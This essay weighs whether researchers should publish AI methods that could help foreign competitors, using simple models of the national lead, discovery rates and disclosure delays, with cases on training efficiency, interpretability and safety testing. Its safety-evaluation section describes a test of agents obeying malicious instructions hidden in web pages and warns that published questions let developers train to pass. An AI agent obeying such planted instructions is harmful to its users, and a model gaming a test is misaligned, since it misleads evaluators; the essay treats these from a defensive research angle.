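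The strongest replies come from people who think methods are too valuable to give away. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks algorithmic insights among the most strategically valuable assets in AI. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. It warns that theft or leakage could compress years of progress. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the coming breakthroughs will matter more than a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger. He expected the key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

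Both replies mainly concern secrets that a leading laboratory already uses. When a competitor steals one, it gains the method and gives nothing back. A published method also reaches other American developers, and outsiders can correct it. Aschenbrenner's example suggests that secrecy can fail without a leak. In 2024, he named RL among the techniques that laboratories had to protect. DeepSeek had already published GRPO by then, and it released R1 with a detailed account of its training about seven months later.

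### A model of the exchange

A small calculation shows how much return flow it would take to make up for a paper's help to a competitor. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real exchange. Suppose an American paper saves Chinese developers *b* months. Chinese papers save American developers *c* months, and a fraction *p* of that saving depends on American openness. The American lead then changes by

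−*b* + *pc*

With *b* = 3, *c* = 2 and *p* = 0.2, the lead shrinks by 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 months. The table keeps *b* at 3 and varies *c* and *p*.

| Share of the return flow that depends on American openness (*p*) | Change in lead if *c* = 2 | Change in lead if *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 months | −3.0 months |
| 0.2 | −2.6 months | −2.2 months |
| 0.5 | −2.0 months | −1.0 month |
| 0.75 | −1.5 months | 0 |
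| 1 | −1.0 month | +1.0 month |

Return flow makes up for the loss only if *p* is greater than *b*/*c*. When *c* is 4, *p* must be greater than 0.75. When *c* is 2, no value of *p* is high enough.

The formula applies only if the leading American developers already have the method. If the method is new to them too and saves them *a* months, the change in the lead is *a* − *b* + *pc*. When *a* equals *b*, the lead stays the same even with no return flow.

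It also assumes that Chinese developers would have made their discoveries anyway, and that American openness affects only whether they publish them. Often the discovery builds on an American paper. Moonshot could not have repaired Muon if Keller Jordan had not released it. Suppose the repairs saved Moonshot a month and later saved American developers a month. Those gains cancel out, but the lead is still shorter by whatever Moonshot gained from the original Muon. A Chinese improvement that returns to America is weaker evidence against the premium than it first appears, because it usually brings American developers level with its inventor rather than ahead.

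### One more paper and a general practice

The value of *p* depends heavily on whether the decision concerns one paper or a whole policy. Suppose that all American papers published in a year save Chinese developers six months, and Chinese papers save American developers eight. If American laboratories stopped publishing, Chinese ones might do the same, and 90 percent of the return flow would disappear. A policy of publishing would then extend the American lead by 7.2 − 6 = 1.2 months.

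Suppose a single paper accounts for half a month of those six. If its author withholds it, Chinese laboratories probably won't notice and will publish as much as before. For this paper *p* is zero, so publishing it shortens the lead by the full half month. A large return flow can therefore be a good reason for a country to keep its research open, but it is little help in deciding whether to publish one more paper.

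Every author can reason this way, but if they all do, the practice that benefited them disappears. An author could instead follow whatever rule would be best for all researchers in the same position. That is a reasonable ethical stance, but one author's restraint or generosity will not decide what the others do. A large laboratory, a funder or a government can have more influence because its rules cover hundreds of papers and people abroad notice them. When NeurIPS announced its sanctions rule, for example, Chinese scientific bodies responded within days.

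Bostrom draws a similar distinction for the speed of research. A general rule requiring openness could reduce investment, because companies would find it harder to profit from their ideas. One laboratory's decision to publish more has little effect on other companies' incentives, so it is more likely to speed up progress. Bostrom notes one economic model in which even a single organization that shares its research freely slows growth by crowding out commercial research, but he thinks publishing theoretical work probably speeds up progress.

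A single publication can influence others if it is part of a visible exchange. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that openness is especially powerful when the parties can increase it step by step. Two companies might each publish one type of safety test, check that the other has done the same, and then move on to something more sensitive. Each step depends on the last, so *p* could be high. An ordinary conference paper is not published on the condition that others reciprocate, and there are few recorded cases of American and Chinese companies answering each other's openness in kind, so zero is a better starting assumption for its *p* than 0.2.

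### Three ways to count the harm

Even a known return flow can count for or against publication, depending on what the researcher is trying to prevent. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) separates the risk that joint research advances AI everywhere from the risk that it helps a rival more than it helps the leader. The table shows both risks for the example with *b* = 3, *c* = 2 and *p* = 0.2, along with the risk of careless deployment.

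| What counts as harm | What to do with return flow | Harm in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller American lead | Subtract it | 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 months |
| Faster progress anywhere | Add it | 3 + 0.4 = 3.4 months |
| Careless deployment | Depends on which methods each side publishes | Months alone don't give a figure |

A researcher who wants to protect the American lead has a reason to treat foreign gains differently from domestic ones. Research flowing back from China reduces the amount at stake but doesn't remove that reason, so any extra weight should apply to the net loss of 2.6 months rather than the full 3.

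If the worry is faster progress anywhere, the extra weight has no basis. A month saved in San Francisco brings dangerous AI closer by as much as a month saved in Hangzhou, and the research that flows back to American labs speeds progress further. Bostrom's reason for concern about speed is that safety research is already fairly open, so it gains less than other AI research from extra openness, and faster progress leaves less time to finish it.

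Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that openness could slow progress. The paper models three laboratories that each decide how much compute to spend on making AI more capable. They race because the first to finish is more likely to win the market, and because each bears only part of the risk that its own speed creates. In the illustrative baseline, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk it added, so they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

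But this requires every laboratory to publish everything at once. Gan points out that in practice releases come late, laboratories keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals. A single paper from one laboratory does not end the race and probably just speeds up the others.

The case for sharing with a competitor is clearest for the third concern, careless deployment. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that countries keep capability research private but publish methods for making AI follow its developers' intentions. If a rival uses these methods, everyone faces less risk of a disaster, and the publisher gives up very little. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when, according to Bucknall and colleagues, it shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union. Both countries wanted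 to avoid an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

AI safety methods are harder to separate from the product. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models both safer and more capable. DeepSeek's use of Constitutional AI also had both effects. A safety method can also make a company confident enough to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

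On this view, withholding a capability method has its own risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind leads to unsafe development. An idealised experiment is weak evidence about real companies, but if they behave the same way, keeping a trailing developer further behind could make it less careful.

### Methods that others would soon find

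Withholding a method only helps for as long as the receiver would have gone without it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this into a formula for the release of open-weight models, and the same reasoning works for papers. Suppose a developer without access finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of *λ* per year, so that the average wait is 1/*λ* years. If the method is worth *q* to that developer, publishing it now adds an expected

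*q* · exp(−*λt*)

to what the developer has at time *t*, compared with withholding it. For a method that a competitor would find in three months on average, *λ* is 4, and after a year publication has added less than 2 percent of *q*. For one that would take two years, *λ* is 0.5 and the figure is 61 percent. The second method matters about 33 times as much as the first, while a premium of 100 percent only doubles the weight of either. A researcher with limited time should therefore spend more of it on judging how soon others would find the method than on choosing a premium.

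Earlier cases suggest short waits for many methods. GRPO had close substitutes when DeepSeek published it, and o1's lead lasted only months. *How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that working inside an AI company is worth about as much as having public information and rumours from 2.5 months in the future. This is one person's estimate and covers much more than methods, though it is close to the median view of the company staff the author asked. Some methods will stay hidden for much longer, and those are the ones worth worrying about.

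Secrecy can also delay defenders more than adversaries. A large foreign laboratory has the engineers and chips to work out a substitute, while a university safety team may have to wait for the paper. In Commey's illustrative baseline, well-resourced adversaries find a substitute in just over a year on average, and the many smaller groups working on defence take about 17 months. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it helps the defenders more. Commey also shows that the result reverses when adversaries are much slower than defenders to find a substitute. With *λ* at 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders after a year. This could apply to a method that takes unusual expertise to discover, if the foreign laboratory lacks that expertise.

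### When a premium changes the decision

A premium matters only if it changes whether a paper should be published. Take the earlier example of a paper that helps two American developers and one Chinese one, and suppose the researcher regards all of that help as harmful. The harm counts as three months without a premium and four with a premium of 100 percent, so the premium changes the decision only if the researcher thinks the paper's benefits would make up for between three and four months of harm. If they would make up for only two months, the paper should stay private with or without the premium, and if they would make up for five, it should be published in both cases.

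The researcher also has options between full publication and silence. Delaying publication postpones the help for everyone. Partial disclosure releases some findings but withholds the details that would help competitors most. Sharing only with chosen recipients lets trusted people use or check the work, but it depends on their discretion and leaves out capable researchers the author doesn't know.

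#### A training-efficiency method

Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to train a model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect lets developers with less compute reach a capability that had been too expensive for them. The performance effect lets any developer get a better model from the compute it already has. The developers with the most compute therefore reach new capabilities first, and the others follow as costs keep falling.

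If the method is new to everyone, publishing it may not reduce the American lead. It helps Chinese developers reach current capabilities more cheaply, but it also helps OpenAI and Anthropic develop more advanced ones. Someone worried only about the lead therefore has little reason to object, while someone worried about faster progress would want to keep the method from all of them. Giving extra weight to the risk of helping foreign developers matters mainly when the researcher works at a leading American laboratory that already uses the method, Chinese developers would need a long time to find it, and the researcher believes that the lead will be used for safety. In that case, the extra weight could reasonably be enough to decide against publishing.

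Delay suits this kind of method best, because the leading laboratory can publish once competitors have probably found a substitute. The six-month embargo at Google DeepMind works this way, though for commercial reasons. Partial disclosure is less useful. If a laboratory announces that it has halved training costs but withholds the equations, competitors learn that such a method is worth looking for, and other researchers cannot check the claim. Sharing the method only with other American developers would protect the national lead, but it would also speed up the race between them.

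#### An interpretability result with a possible capability use

Interpretability research has already helped developers improve their products. In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of sparse autoencoders for seven of its models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The Qwen autoencoders use 50 or 100 features at a time, out of at least 32,000. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, had developed the technique to find out what models represent internally.

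The Qwen team used it to fix faults. When a model answered an English question partly in Chinese, the team found a feature linked to Chinese text that was unusually active. The team then suppressed that feature by changing the model's internal vector *h* to *h* + *αd*, where *d* is the feature's direction and *α* is negative, and the Chinese disappeared. The team also used features in training, to discourage unwanted language switching and endless repetition, and outside training, to detect toxic text in several languages. These are useful improvements to a Chinese product, but none is a large jump in capability. Alibaba published the tools, so American safety researchers can now use them to study Qwen.

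A finding about how models work can sometimes lead to a bigger gain. The Qwen team's work on gated attention built on earlier analysis of attention sinks, the surplus weight that attention heads put on the first token of a text. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the gates removed the sinks and improved training. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites the study of attention sinks as an example of analysis that led to fundamental improvements.

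Other cases are disputed. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses H3, an alternative to the transformer that some safety researchers took as a warning about publishing interpretability work. One commenter replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much, because most attempts to build extra structure into networks eventually fail. H3 has done better than that reply suggests, since it was a forerunner of the Mamba layers in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, but it is still hard to say how much of its design came from interpretability.

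The commenters on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research* disagree about whether publishing generally helps safety more than capabilities. One argues that it clearly does, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. Another replies that the two can't be separated, because a tool that explained a network well enough to make it safe would also show how to improve it. On that view, today's tools are harmless mainly because they don't work very well, and nobody can tell in advance which insight will help capabilities more. A third view is that tools improve through wide use, and that letting everyone look inside their models is worth a six-month acceleration in capabilities over five years.

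Giving extra weight to foreign receivers would rarely change the decision to publish interpretability research. The possible capability gain is uncertain for every receiver, and a developer with weak safety practices may have the most to learn from the safety findings. The researcher should publish an ordinary result, such as a new way to detect a feature. If the work also points to a specific and much more efficient network design, it makes sense to publish the analysis without the design, since the analysis can often stand alone. The researcher can then treat the design like any other efficiency method and ask a few interpretability specialists to check it first. Delaying the whole result would hold back safety research to prevent a capability use that may never appear.

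#### A safety evaluation

Suppose a researcher has built a test of whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the web pages they read. A foreign developer that uses the test may find and fix a weakness before it harms customers. Chinese developers publish few safety results, and DeepSeek's agents did badly on this kind of test, so they are among those that could benefit most. On the careless-deployment view, the extra weight would count against sharing the test with the developers that have the worst safety record, even though the researcher should most want to reach them. The test might make their products more competitive, but that probably wouldn't outweigh the benefit of fewer hijacked agents.

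The details of the test need more care than the idea behind it. If the researcher publishes every question, developers in any country can train their models to pass without making them safer. It is better to publish the method, the scoring rules and some examples, and to keep the remaining questions for independent testers, who can include people in both countries. Bucknall and colleagues report that China became the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017 and has remained so, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors.

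Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations a harder area for cooperation between rivals than shared protocols or ways of verifying claims about AI systems, partly because a test of whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons may contain sensitive information. A researcher should share such a test only with a few vetted recipients. The reason for withholding it applies equally to American and Chinese startups, and putting extra weight on foreign access adds little to a rule that already excludes nearly everyone. Government testers in the two countries could still agree on what to measure and how to report it without exchanging the test questions.

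Delay is useful when a test reveals a weakness that attackers could exploit. The researcher can tell the affected developers first and publish after they have had time to repair it. If repairs happen at a rate of *μ* per year and attackers discover the weakness independently at a rate of *λ*, Commey's formula gives the chance that the repair comes first, within a delay of *τ* years, as

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) · (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

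If repairs take about five months on average and discovery takes just over a year, a six-month delay succeeds about 60 percent of the time. If repairs take two years and discovery takes three months, even a one-year delay succeeds only 11 percent of the time. If the weakness also affects DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek should get the early warning too, because leaving it out would expose everyone who uses those models, including the American companies that have built products on them.
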